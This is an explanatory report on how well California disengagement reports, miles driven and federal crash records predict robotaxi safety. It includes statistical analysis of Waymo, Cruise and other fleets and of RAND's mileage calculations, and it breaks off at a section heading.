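# Disengagement rates, mileage and crash records as predictors of robotaxi safety

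## What disengagements, miles and crash rates count

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers for hire with no human at the wheel. Companies have tested such cars on American roads for more than a decade, and developers, regulators and journalists have judged them mainly by how often a human had to take over, how many miles the cars drove without a serious failure, and how often they crashed. Almost everyone who cites these records of past driving wants to know how the cars will drive in the future. An official deciding on a permit, for example, wants to know how the car will drive without a test driver, and a city council wants to know whether a good record in Phoenix will hold on its own streets. How useful the records are for such predictions depends on what each one counts and leaves out.

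### Level 4 cars and where they work

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines levels of driving automation. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, explains them. At Level 2, which many new cars offer, the system steers and controls the speed, but the human must always watch the road. At Level 3, the human may stop watching under certain conditions but must take over when the system asks. Robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles, which do all the driving within stated conditions, with no human ready to take over. A Level 5 vehicle would do all the driving under any conditions, but none exists.

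Those stated conditions make up the operational design domain, meaning the places, road types, speeds, weather and hours in which an automated driving system is meant to work. The company defines the domain itself, whereas a human driving licence covers snow even if the holder has never driven in it. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for commercial service, requires an applicant to list the common conditions its cars cannot handle reliably, such as snow, fog, black ice, wet roads and construction zones, and to explain how a car will react to them.

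### From safety driver to paid rides

A company normally starts testing with a safety driver, a trained person in the car who watches the system and takes over when necessary. Later it removes the safety driver and tests the car empty or with passengers who ride free. Finally it opens the service to the public and charges fares. Driverless miles are miles with no human driver in the car, with or without passengers. Waymo calls them "rider-only" miles.

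Driverless cars still get help from people. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes a remote driver, who steers and brakes from a distance, from a remote assistant, who gives the car information or a revised goal when it encounters a situation it cannot handle. The software is still driving during remote assistance, so the assistance does not count as a takeover.

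California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, driverless testing, and deployment. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates commercial passenger carriers. In June 2026, 36 companies held the permit for testing with a safety driver, six had received one for driverless testing, and three had received one for driverless deployment, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing.

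Five companies supply most of the evidence on how well the records predicted anything:

- Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It now operates in 15 US cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026), and gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, a figure in UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. In November 2026 it suspended paid freeway trips in every market after the California DMV barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, as the Bulgarian newspaper Сега reported in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026).
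- Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, lost its driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024.
- Uber, the ride-hailing company, tested its own self-driving cars until it sold the programme to another developer, Aurora, at the end of 2020.
- Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs a purpose-built vehicle without a steering wheel and is adding cities.
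- Tesla sells a Level 2 system to car owners and has also run its own robotaxi service since 2025, which it is expanding.

### The three records

A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving during testing, started by the system or by the safety driver. The California DMV required each company with a testing permit to report its autonomous miles and its disengagements, with their causes, every year, until the new rules of April 2026 ended that requirement. Press reports usually quoted miles per disengagement, which is the autonomous miles divided by the number of disengagements. The California State Assembly paper explains that the old rules covered only switches that followed a detected failure of the technology or that safety required. Switching the system off to go to lunch did not count, and the company had to decide which takeovers safety had required. The requirement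 did not cover commercial deployment, so a fleet's disengagement record ended when it began carrying the public.

Miles without a serious failure is a looser measure. It is the distance a fleet has covered before, or between, failures of a kind usually chosen by the company making the claim. A fleet can drive a very long way without a death even if it often has minor scrapes. The mileage comes from the companies' own logs. In California, companies also report some of it to the state. The DMV has long received test mileage, and the Public Utilities Commission receives quarterly reports on trips and miles from the passenger services it has approved.

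A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven, normally given per million miles. Dividing by miles is important when a fleet is growing. The Los Angeles Times found from federal data that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025, while Waymo has reported fewer crashes per million miles in each year since 2023. Both can be true if the cars drove far more miles. The problem is that the crash counts come from a federal regulator and the mileage comes mostly from the company.

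### The federal crash order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety standards and defects, issued the Standing General Order in June 2021. The order requires named companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the end of the crash. This window includes crashes in which the software hands over control or shuts down just before impact.

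Originally, companies had to file a report whenever an automated car touched another road user or property and someone alleged damage, however slight. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, raised the threshold for minor crashes. Companies must still report within five days any crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, a vehicle needs a tow, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car is hit. They report lesser crashes monthly, and only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, the automated car was the only vehicle involved, or it struck another vehicle or object.

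The amended order therefore excludes a fairly narrow set of crashes from reporting. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes the typical case, in which another vehicle hits the automated car, the damage is below $1,000 and nothing else serious happens. IIHS illustrates the old rules with a car that scrapes its undercarriage on the way into a parking lot, but the amended order still seems to cover that scrape because no other vehicle was involved. The change should cause a fall in crash reports in mid-2025 that is unrelated to driving. A larger share of the remaining reports also involves crashes in which the robotaxi hit something.

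Makers of Level 2 systems have a lighter reporting duty: they must report only severe crashes, and a tow alone does not make a crash reportable. Crash counts for Tesla owners' cars and for Waymo's robotaxis therefore measure different things, even though the same federal programme collects both.

The order also lets companies ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened. Outsiders would want all three to work out whether unfamiliar conditions caused a crash.

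No national rule requires companies to report mileage. Responding to comments in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA declined to add fleet mileage to the order because of the extra burden. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects, not a programme for comparing companies' technology. It can still demand mileage in an investigation. Its position is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, but it leaves everyone else without a denominator for crash rates. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. According to IIHS, the other companies do not, so its researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Waymo's rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same places.

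Even when a fleet's mileage is known, its reported crash rate can't be compared directly with a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers. People leave about half of all crashes unreported, whereas a company that fails to report risks fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. Researchers therefore keep only police-reportable crashes, those serious enough that a reasonable person would report them to the police. IIHS applied this filter to 736 crashes from several companies between 2021 and 2024 and kept 22% of them, so a crash rate can differ by a factor of four or five depending on which crashes it counts.

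### Recalls of software

US law treats an automated driving system as motor vehicle equipment. If the software has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, the manufacturer must notify NHTSA and fix every affected vehicle. This counts as a recall even when the fix is an over-the-air software update.

Recall filings can describe very specifically the situation in which the software failed, which mileage totals and crash rates don't do, though usually only after a car has encountered it on the road. In October 2021 a test car of Pony.ai, a Chinese-American developer, hit a centre divider and a traffic sign in California. The California State Assembly paper attributes the crash to a tiny rounding discrepancy that a diagnostic function could misread as an error in the car's location. The automated system shut down, and the car struck the sign within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai recalled three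 vehicles. Cruise recalled its software over inappropriate hard braking, which had led to rear-end collisions, and NHTSA closed its investigation in August 2024.

### Same conditions, new conditions

A record can support a prediction that the cars will keep performing as they have on the same kinds of road, in the same weather and traffic, or a prediction that they will perform as well in conditions the record hardly contains. People often move from the first prediction to the second without noticing, and arithmetic shows why that is risky.

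A crash rate is an average over all the miles in the record, so each condition counts in proportion to its exposure, the share of miles driven in it. If *w* is that share and *r* is the crash rate in that condition, the overall rate is the sum of *w* × *r* over all conditions. Suppose a hypothetical fleet drives 99.9% of its miles on dry roads, with one crash per million miles, and 0.1% on snow, with fifty per million. Its overall rate is 0.999 + 0.05, or about 1.05 crashes per million miles, which gives no sign of the problem with snow. If the same cars with the same software moved to a city where 10% of the miles are snowy, the rate would be 0.9 + 5, or 5.9. The original rate was accurate for the miles recorded, but a forecast for the new city based on it would be too low by a factor of more than five.

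Of the crashes that companies reported to NHTSA between 2021 and mid-2026, 1,352 happened in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. Every other state had fewer than 100. Crash counts are only a rough guide to where the cars drove, but they suggest that national figures mostly describe driving in three states whose main robotaxi cities get little snow. Long records are also an imperfect basis for prediction because companies keep changing the software, so some of the miles were driven with versions no longer in use.

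### Records as gates

Regulators use these records to decide which companies may advance from one permit to the next. California's 2018 rules set no minimum mileage for this. Under the rules its DMV adopted in April 2026, a company testing light vehicles such as robotaxis must drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it can apply for driverless testing, and another 50,000 driverless miles before it can apply for deployment (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles in each phase. The applicant must also submit its crash reports and records of hard braking, and describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use.

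Fifty thousand miles is not much. Permit holders in California drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, so together they covered that distance about every two days. The requirement may well be a useful check that a company can run cars at all, but it provides little evidence about rare events. The DMV evidently does not rely on it alone, since it also asks for the safety case.

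The rules partly account for new conditions. A company that already has a permit and wants to change how it operates must generally drive another 25,000 miles, and the legal blog Inside Global Tech counts seven kinds of change that require a modified permit, including a change in the days of operation. The California DMV also requires the original 50,000 miles to be driven "throughout the operational design domain". Only the rule for heavy trucks adds that the miles must cover all the conditions in which the system is intended to operate. Because the domain includes weather by definition, a strict official could read the same requirement into the rule for light vehicles. But that rule sets no minimum for any single condition, so as worded, a company whose domain includes fog could apparently qualify after driving in fog on only one morning.

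## California's disengagement reports, 2014 to 2026

Companies disliked having to file California's annual disengagement reports, as the title of Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020) suggests. But Claims Journal pointed out that the reports were the only standardized measure of self-driving technology available to the American public. Journalists and analysts therefore used them to rank the companies.

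### How a takeover became a reported number

Under section 227.50 of the state's testing rules, a company had to report an event that met two conditions, according to *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues. The event had to concern either a failure of the technology or the safe operation of the car, and it had to require the safety driver to switch off the automated mode and "take immediate manual control of the vehicle". Each company judged for itself whether an event met both conditions.

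Banerjee and colleagues describe an early case in Mountain View, where a pedestrian began to cross in front of a Waymo prototype at an intersection. The software decided to yield, but the car did not stop, so the safety driver took control as a precaution. One car was yielding just ahead and another was changing lanes behind, so the driver could do little except brake, and the car behind hit the Waymo. Waymo logged events like this as "Disengage for a recklessly behaving road user" or "incorrect behavior prediction", and a typical entry added only the month and the type of road. The driver behind was legally at fault, but Banerjee and colleagues thought the automated car bore a significant share of the responsibility, which a reader could not have inferred from the first label.

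Most takeovers end without a crash, and companies differed over which ones to report. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, found that each company used its own definition of a disengagement. After a takeover, Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, and it disregarded the event if nothing bad would have followed. For example, if a safety driver braked because a cyclist wobbled, Waymo would include the takeover in its annual report to the DMV if the simulated car hit the cyclist, but not if the simulated car slowed down in time without help.

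Simulating what would have happened without a takeover is a sensible way to separate overcautious takeovers from necessary ones. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the safety consultancy Adelard, write that about one in five of the manual disengagements Waymo reported would have led to a collision in its simulations, so the company seems to have kept many events that would not have ended in a crash. But the result depends on how well the simulator predicts what other road users would have done if the car had kept going. The public files did not show how many takeovers Waymo had discarded, so nobody outside the company could check its filtering.

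For each disengagement it reported, a company gave the date, the vehicle's identification number, whether a driver was present, who started the disengagement, the type of road and a description of the cause. The reporting year ran from December to November, and the report was due on 1 January, according to CollisionWeek. New permit holders had longer, so a company that received its permit in 2020 did not have to file until January 2022. The DMV suspended Kaizr's permit in February 2021 for testing on the road without filing a report, according to The Robot Report.

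The DMV offered no fixed list of causes, so companies developed stock phrases. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, counted 6,584 disengagements in the reports for 2023 but only 312 different descriptions. Ward also mentions researchers who tried to build virtual test scenarios from the reports up to 2022 but found that many entries contained too little information to reconstruct what had happened.

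The early files were even messier. Banerjee and colleagues had to run text recognition on scanned forms that differed from company to company. In one Volkswagen entry, the safety driver apparently took almost four hours to respond to an alert. Banerjee and colleagues suspected a mistake but could not confirm it. Collecting a long series of reports also took some effort, because the DMV archived those older than two years and supplied them by email. Tan (2022) put a set of the original files online in *04 CA DMV Mileage and Disengagement Reports*.

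### The figures for Waymo, Cruise and others

In its first report, Waymo listed 341 disengagements in 424,332 miles, or 0.8 per thousand miles. For 2016 it reported 124 in 635,868 miles, or 0.2 per thousand. Waymo attributed this "four-fold improvement" to more capable and mature software and hardware in its blog post *Accelerating the pace of learning*. The table gives miles per reported disengagement for Waymo and its main rival, so a higher number is better.

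| Reporting year | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,244 | 2 |
| 2016 | 5,128 | 65 |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 |
| 2020 | about 30,000 | 28,520 |
| 2022 | about 17,000 | about 96,000 |

The blog post *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* gives Waymo's miles per disengagement as about 5,600 in 2017 and 11,000 in 2018, so the figure rose every year up to 2020. In 2021 it fell to about 7,900, roughly a quarter of the year before. TechYes reports that Waymo had 21 disengagements in 2020 and 292 in 2021. Its test mileage also grew, from almost 629,000 to more than 2.3 million, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *california dmv stats reveal autonomous driving safety efforts*. The extra mileage explains only part of the increase in disengagements, because the rate rose from 0.033 to 0.126 per thousand miles.

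Other companies' figures varied widely. In 2016 Bosch reported 1,442 disengagements in 983 miles, more than one a mile, and Tesla reported 182 in 550 miles. BMW reported one in 638 miles, which ranked it second in the state, after Waymo, by miles per disengagement, but a second disengagement would have halved its figure. Banerjee and colleagues left BMW out of their analysis because they could draw no conclusion from a single event.

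Statewide averages mostly reflect whichever company filed the most reports. According to Khan and colleagues, Apple alone submitted about 73% of the 8,216 disengagements reported for 2022 and 49% of the 6,562 for 2023. They also describe an earlier study of the period up to November 2018, in which two companies had filed about 147,000 of the 159,840 disengagements. *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* gives 39,000 disengagements over 14 million miles for 2019 to 2022, or about one every 360 miles. During that period, the two companies closest to a driverless service reported one every several thousand miles or more.

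The disengagement reports contain little about driverless cars. For the year to November 2023, permit holders reported 5,801,069 test miles with a safety driver and 3,267,792 without one, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024). Juliussen (2024), in *California DMV Disengagement Report 2023*, notes that companies reported few disengagements for the driverless cars because only hardware and software faults could produce one. A driverless car may well get into the same trouble as a supervised one, but it has no safety driver to take over.

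### What changes the rate besides the software

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, state that the disengagement rate is not an indicator of safety. They distinguish passive disengagements, which the car starts when it detects a fault or a danger, from active ones, which the driver starts when the car has noticed nothing wrong. Both depend on the driver to react quickly and correctly. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly, because they don't trust the car with an unfamiliar traffic pattern or the ride is uncomfortable. They also sometimes miss a real danger that, by luck, has no consequences and so does not appear in the data.

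Suppose a car gets into *h* dangerous situations per mile, and the driver or the system disengages in time in a share *d* of them. Suppose also that drivers make *f* unnecessary takeovers per mile, and that the company reports a share *q* of all disengagements. The reported rate per mile is then *q*(*hd* + *f*). Predicting how the car will drive without a safety driver requires knowing *h*, but the public sees only the reported rate.

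A hypothetical fleet encounters one dangerous situation per 10,000 miles. In the first year, its drivers catch 90% of these and also make four unnecessary takeovers per 10,000 miles. The company reports half of all disengagements, so its reported rate is 0.5 × (0.9 + 4), or 2.45 per 10,000 miles, which is one every 4,100 miles. In the second year, the software is the same but the drivers trust it more. They make only one unnecessary takeover per 10,000 miles and catch only 70% of the dangerous situations. The reported rate falls to 0.5 × (0.7 + 1), or 0.85, which is one every 11,800 miles. The company can report almost three times as many miles per disengagement, even though the software hasn't improved and its drivers miss three times as many dangerous situations.

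There is some evidence that drivers do relax. Banerjee and colleagues found that safety drivers reacted more slowly as the cars accumulated miles, with correlations of 0.19 for Waymo and 0.11 for Mercedes-Benz. Both correlations are weak, and even the larger accounts for less than 4% of the variation in reaction times. The DMV measured reaction time from the moment the car alerted the driver, so the data cannot show whether drivers became slower to notice dangers that the car had missed. Zhao and colleagues are more concerned about that kind of lapse, and they expect better software to cause it, because a driver who rarely needs to intervene pays less attention and is slower to believe that this time the car needs help.

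Drivers started most of the disengagements, 89% in 2022 and 84% in 2023 according to Khan and colleagues. They add that many of these takeovers were precautions by drivers who had been told to disengage if they had any doubt. This instruction protects the public but raises the company's disengagement rate. A company concerned about its ranking could have told its drivers to wait a little longer, or reported fewer of their takeovers. Zhao and colleagues warn of this incentive to improve the rate rather than safety. They do not show that any company acted on it, and it would be hard to detect from the public files.

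The type of road also affects disengagement rates, but it is hard to say by how much. Bloomfield and colleagues expect cars to disengage less on limited-access highways than on crowded city streets, but a study of the reports up to 2018, summarised by Ward, found that cars were less likely to disengage on streets than on freeways. The reports cannot settle this because companies gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven. In 2022, 60% of disengagements happened on streets, which could mean that streets are difficult or that the cars spent most of their time there. By 2023 the share had dropped to 24%, perhaps only because testing had moved to other types of road.

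Zhao and colleagues also object to extrapolating the trend. They had earlier fitted software reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's data. These models assume that engineers find and fix faults during testing, and they use the pattern of past failures to predict when the next will occur. The models forecast Waymo's disengagements well. Zhao and colleagues recommend them for planning road tests but reject them for deciding whether a car is safe enough, because a downward trend over many software updates does not mean that each update was an improvement. The latest update might have made the car much worse, and the model's predictions would not reflect this until failures began to occur sooner than predicted.

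Waymo's miles per disengagement grew by a factor of about 2.3 between 2019 and 2020, to about 30,000. Another year of the same growth would have brought the figure to about 68,000, but in 2021 it fell to about 7,900. According to TechYes, Waymo attributed the drop to the introduction of a new vehicle. That is plausible, and it would mean that the earlier record, built up mostly on other vehicles, was a poor guide to how the new one would perform.

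### The companies' complaints and the case for the reports

The Robot Report wrote in 2021 that most self-driving companies, including Waymo and Cruise, had called the reports misleading. Cruise co-founder Kyle Vogt had published an essay called "The Disengagement Myth". Khan and colleagues cite it for a list of reasons why a car might disengage: a situation that needs urgent attention, a driver's caution or preference, courtesy to other road users, and limitations or errors in the software. A disengagement to wave another car through adds as much to the annual total as one that prevents a collision, provided that the company reports both.

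The companies had an interest in discrediting a disengagement rate that could embarrass them, but they also advertised it when it looked good. Cruise announced on its blog that it had averaged one reportable disengagement per 28,520 miles in 2020, and one per more than 60,000 miles in the second half of that year. Waymo had also publicized the fourfold fall in its rate in 2016. The companies' criticisms are still mostly right, because they agree with those of Zhao and colleagues, who had no fleet to defend. When the DMV released the reports for 2023, it made clear that it did not want people to use disengagement reports to compare companies.

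The reports can still be used to compare a company with its own past. Brad Templeton wrote in *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* (2022) that there usually wasn't much to learn from them, "but we can compare year to year". This is reasonable because a company that applies the same definition on similar roads with similarly trained drivers has roughly constant *d*, *f* and *q*, so a large fall in its rate probably means that its software has improved.

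Banerjee and colleagues found that Waymo's median disengagement rate per car fell almost eightfold over three years and that the differences between its cars shrank. At most of the other companies, the median fell but the spread between cars grew, so the worst cars did not improve along with the typical one. Across all companies, the logarithm of disengagements per mile had a correlation of −0.87 with the logarithm of miles driven, which is strong evidence that more testing is associated with fewer disengagements per mile. Better software very probably explains some of the decline, since some of these cars initially disengaged every mile or two.

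But companies do not keep conditions constant for long. They change vehicles, move to harder streets once the easy ones become routine, and test new features that they expect to fail. IDTechEx, a market research firm, uses miles per disengagement as a proxy for safety when it forecasts the industry's progress, but it cautioned that "not all miles are equal" when Waymo dropped out of the top three in 2021. Waymo's rate got four times worse in one year, and outsiders cannot tell how much of such a change, in either direction, comes from the software.

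### Do cars that disengage more also crash more?

If the disengagement rate measures safety, companies with more disengagements per mile should also have more crashes per mile. Most studies on the subject instead compare total disengagements, crashes and miles. These totals all increase when a company drives more, so they would probably correlate even if disengagement rates were unrelated to crash rates.

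The earliest of these studies, by Dixit, Chand and Nair in 2016, used the reports up to November 2015. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) reports that the study found crashes rose with mileage. The study also found that months with more automatic disengagements had more manual ones. Both findings concern totals. Favarò, Eurich and Nader added another year of reports and also looked at totals. They found that cumulative disengagements rose with cumulative mileage and that there was one crash for every 178 disengagements.

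Banerjee and colleagues counted 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents over 1,116,605 miles, or one accident for every 127 disengagements. Song and colleagues, citing the same work, say that only 23% of the crashes involved a disengagement. That would be about ten crashes, or one for every 500 or so disengagements. People sometimes read the first ratio as the chance that a disengagement leads to a crash, which would overstate that chance.

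The ratio of crashes to disengagements also varies too much to serve as a conversion factor. In the larger set of reports up to 2018, which included 124 crashes, it was about one crash per 1,300 disengagements, largely because two companies had reported so many disengagements. Even Waymo's ratio went from one crash per 38 disengagements in the first report to one per eight in the next.

Banerjee and colleagues did compare rates between companies, but the close match they found between disengagements and accidents came largely from how they calculated accident rates. By their figures, Cruise had 238 times as many disengagements per mile as Waymo and 214 times as many accidents per mile. They calculated each company's accident rate by dividing its median disengagement rate by its number of disengagements per accident. That number was almost the same for both companies (20 for Cruise and 18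 for Waymo), so the two ratios were bound to be nearly equal.

They also report a correlation of 0.98 between accidents per mile and miles driven, and interpret it as a sign that companies quickly fix the problems behind accidents. Taken literally, however, the correlation means that cars crashed more often per mile the further they had driven. The interpretation would require a negative correlation, so it is hard to know what to make of the result.

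As a cleaner test, the next table takes their raw counts and divides each company's disengagements and accidents by its miles. It covers the four companies that reported both accidents and mileage between 2014 and 2016. Delphi is a car parts supplier.

| Company | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Accidents per million miles | Number of accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.44 | 24 | 25 |
| Nissan | 24 | 179 | 1 |
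| Cruise | 28 | 1,398 | 14 |
| Delphi | 29 | 51 | 1 |

Waymo had the lowest disengagement and accident rates, which is some evidence that the two are linked. But Nissan, Cruise and Delphi disengaged about equally often, while Cruise had 28 times as many accidents per mile as Delphi. Delphi had only one accident, but chance alone does not explain the gap. The 95% confidence interval for Delphi's rate reaches up to about 280 accidents per million miles, and Cruise's reaches down to only about 760. Differences in roads probably explain much of the gap. In these years, disengagement rates might have distinguished a mature programme from an immature one, but they could not have ranked the immature programmes by accident rate.

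Comparing Waymo's own results across reporting periods is more informative, because it removes the differences between companies. Between the first and second periods, Waymo's disengagements per mile fell by a factor of four, but its accidents rose from nine to 16, or from 21 to 25 per million miles.

Twenty-five accidents are too few to show that the small increase was real, but they are enough to rule out a fall as large as the one in disengagements. If accidents per mile had also dropped by a factor of four, about 18 of the 25 would be expected in the first period, and the chance of seeing nine or fewer would be well under one in a thousand. Zhao and colleagues mention an earlier statistical study with a similar result, in which the accident rate of automated vehicles appeared constant over time.

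Song and colleagues studied a longer period, covering 168 crashes between 2015 and 2019 in which the car had been in automated mode before the collision or the disengagement. Waymo had 15 crashes per million test miles and Cruise had 67, more than four times as many. Yet in 2019, the year with the most test miles, the two companies' disengagement rates were within 10% of each other, so nobody could have inferred the difference in crash rates from that year's disengagement reports. The comparison is rough because the crash rates cover five years and the disengagement rates only one, and because Cruise tested mainly in San Francisco and Waymo mainly in Santa Clara County.

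The details of the crashes help explain why the link is so weak. In 62% of them one vehicle rear-ended another, and in 41% the automated car was standing still. Only 24% involved a disengagement. A car that other drivers keep hitting from behind may have a real problem, perhaps because it stops where they don't expect it to, but its safety driver has little reason to take over and often no time.

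Even perfect disengagement and crash rates would be hard to interpret, because a dangerous situation can end in either a takeover or a crash while a safety driver is in the car. An alert driver takes over more often and prevents more crashes. Differences between drivers therefore push the two rates in opposite directions, while differences between cars push them in the same direction. A weak correlation could mean that disengagements have little to do with danger, or that good supervision is hiding the connection. For this reason, Song and colleagues warn that crash rates from supervised testing do not show how safe the automated system is on its own.

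Waymo's simulations offer another way to estimate crashes from disengagements. Bloomfield and colleagues put Waymo's 2019 rate at 76 disengagements per million miles. If all of those had been manual and one in five would have ended in a collision, the unsupervised car would have had about 15 extra collisions per million miles. If only half had been manual, as in Waymo's earliest reports, the figure would be about eight. The human crash rate that Bloomfield and colleagues quote is 4.7 per million miles, but it leaves out many minor bumps that a simulator would count. So the estimate is crude, and the one-in-five share may not have held in 2019. But it addresses the right question, which is what the car would have done if nobody had intervened, and only Waymo had the data to answer that properly.

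### Cruise and Waymo before 2023

The reports for 2021 and 2022 came out as Waymo and Cruise were moving towards large driverless services in San Francisco. Waymo fell to about 7,900 miles per disengagement in 2021 and dropped out of the top three, then recovered to about 17,000 in 2022. Cruise reported nine disengagements in about 863,000 miles in 2022, or nearly 96,000 miles per disengagement, between five and six times Waymo's figure. The difference is too large to be due to chance, even with so few disengagements. At the low end of the 95% range, Cruise would still have had about 50,000 miles per disengagement, three times Waymo's figure.

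The 2022 ranking put Cruise ahead of Waymo, but California withdrew Cruise's driverless permits after the pedestrian crash of October 2023, while Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand. The ranking would have misled anyone who used it to judge which fleet was readier to drive without supervision.

The disengagement reports ranked Cruise well ahead of the state's other leading company, and later events suggested the opposite order. This was the most important comparison the reports ever had to support. One crash does not prove that Cruise's cars were worse overall, and a ranking can be right on average but wrong in a single case. The older crash rates from supervised testing did match the order that later events suggested, but the two companies tested in different areas, which makes the match weaker evidence.

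The reports also left out much of what mattered in 2023, including commercial trips and remote assistance. Most importantly, a disengagement record ends when the safety driver takes over, so it cannot show how a driverless car behaves after a collision.

### Why California dropped the requirement

The California DMV published a draft of its new rules for automated vehicles in April 2025 and took comments until June. Commenters asked it to replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures that affect the driving task, which the draft had defined only in the rules for commercial deployment. They argued that the existing requirement could lead to burdensome over-reporting of routine deactivations unrelated to safety. The DMV accepted the change in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, which accompanied the revised draft of December 2025. It released disengagement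 reports for the year to November 2025 in February 2026, and the new rules ended the requirement in April 2026.

The California DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it had removed disengagement reporting because the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report only the cases in which a safety driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The department expects these reports to reflect actual performance problems instead of operational decisions or cautious safety practices.

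That judgement fits the evidence, but the department's description of its old rule conflicts with how others have read it. The department wrote that section 227.50 had required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". Banerjee and colleagues took the rule to cover only failures and takeovers that safety required, and the state legislature's more recent background paper describes it the same way. Under that narrower reading, Waymo could leave out takeovers that its simulations showed to be unnecessary. If the department's description is correct, Waymo should have reported those too, and its published rate was too low for years.

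## The statistics of miles driven without a failure

The California rules that ended disengagement reporting also set minimum mileages for permits, and developers often quote much higher mileages as evidence that their cars are safe. How much a given mileage proves depends on how rare the failure is.

### What a clean record proves

*Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the US research institute RAND, calculates how far a fleet would have to drive without a failure to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A failure can be a death, an injury or a crash, as long as the fleet is compared with the human rate for the same kind of event.

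Suppose a car has a chance *p* of failing in any one mile, and each mile is independent of the others. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to exp(−*pn*) when *p* is small. A tester wants a car with this failure rate to have only a small chance, say 5%, of completing the test without a failure. Setting exp(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives *pn* = ln 20, which is about 3, so the fleet needs to drive about 3/*p* miles without a failure.

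The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The 5% is the chance that a fleet with the human death rate would get through 275 million miles without a death. The chance that the fleet is as safe as human drivers also depends on how likely the cars were to be safe before anyone tested them. "95% confidence" is often mistaken for this second chance.

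By the same formula, a record of 50,000 miles without a crash, California's minimum distance, supports only the claim that a car crashes at most once per 17,000 miles. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 530,000 miles, so the crash-free record can't rule out a crash rate about 30 times the human one.

The required distance is shortest when no one dies during the test. One death raises the distance needed for the same claim from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*, or 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 578 million.

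### Measuring the rate itself

Measuring a failure rate takes far more miles than showing that it is below some limit. If a fleet has *x* failures, chance alone gives that count a 95% margin of error of about ±1.96√*x*, which is 1.96/√*x* as a share of *x*. To reduce that share to 20%, √*x* must be 9.8, so the fleet must have 96 failures. At human drivers' death rate, 96 deaths would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the 100-car fleet.

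The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results for deaths and for two more common kinds of failure. The last row shows how far a fleet that really is 20% safer than human drivers must drive to have an 80% chance of proving that it is safer.

| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
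| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a fleet 20% safer than humans is safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distance needed depends heavily on how much safer the cars are than human drivers. If their death rate were only 5% lower, proving it would take 215 billion miles. If it were 80% lower, the same kind of calculation gives roughly 580 million miles for an 87% chance of proving it.

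These are minimum distances, because the calculation assumes that the human fatality rate is known and fixed. Kalra and Paddock noted that the rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and that allowing for this uncertainty would require even more miles. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. At the time, Google's fleet had driven only about 1.3 million miles.

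### What Waymo's mileage can support

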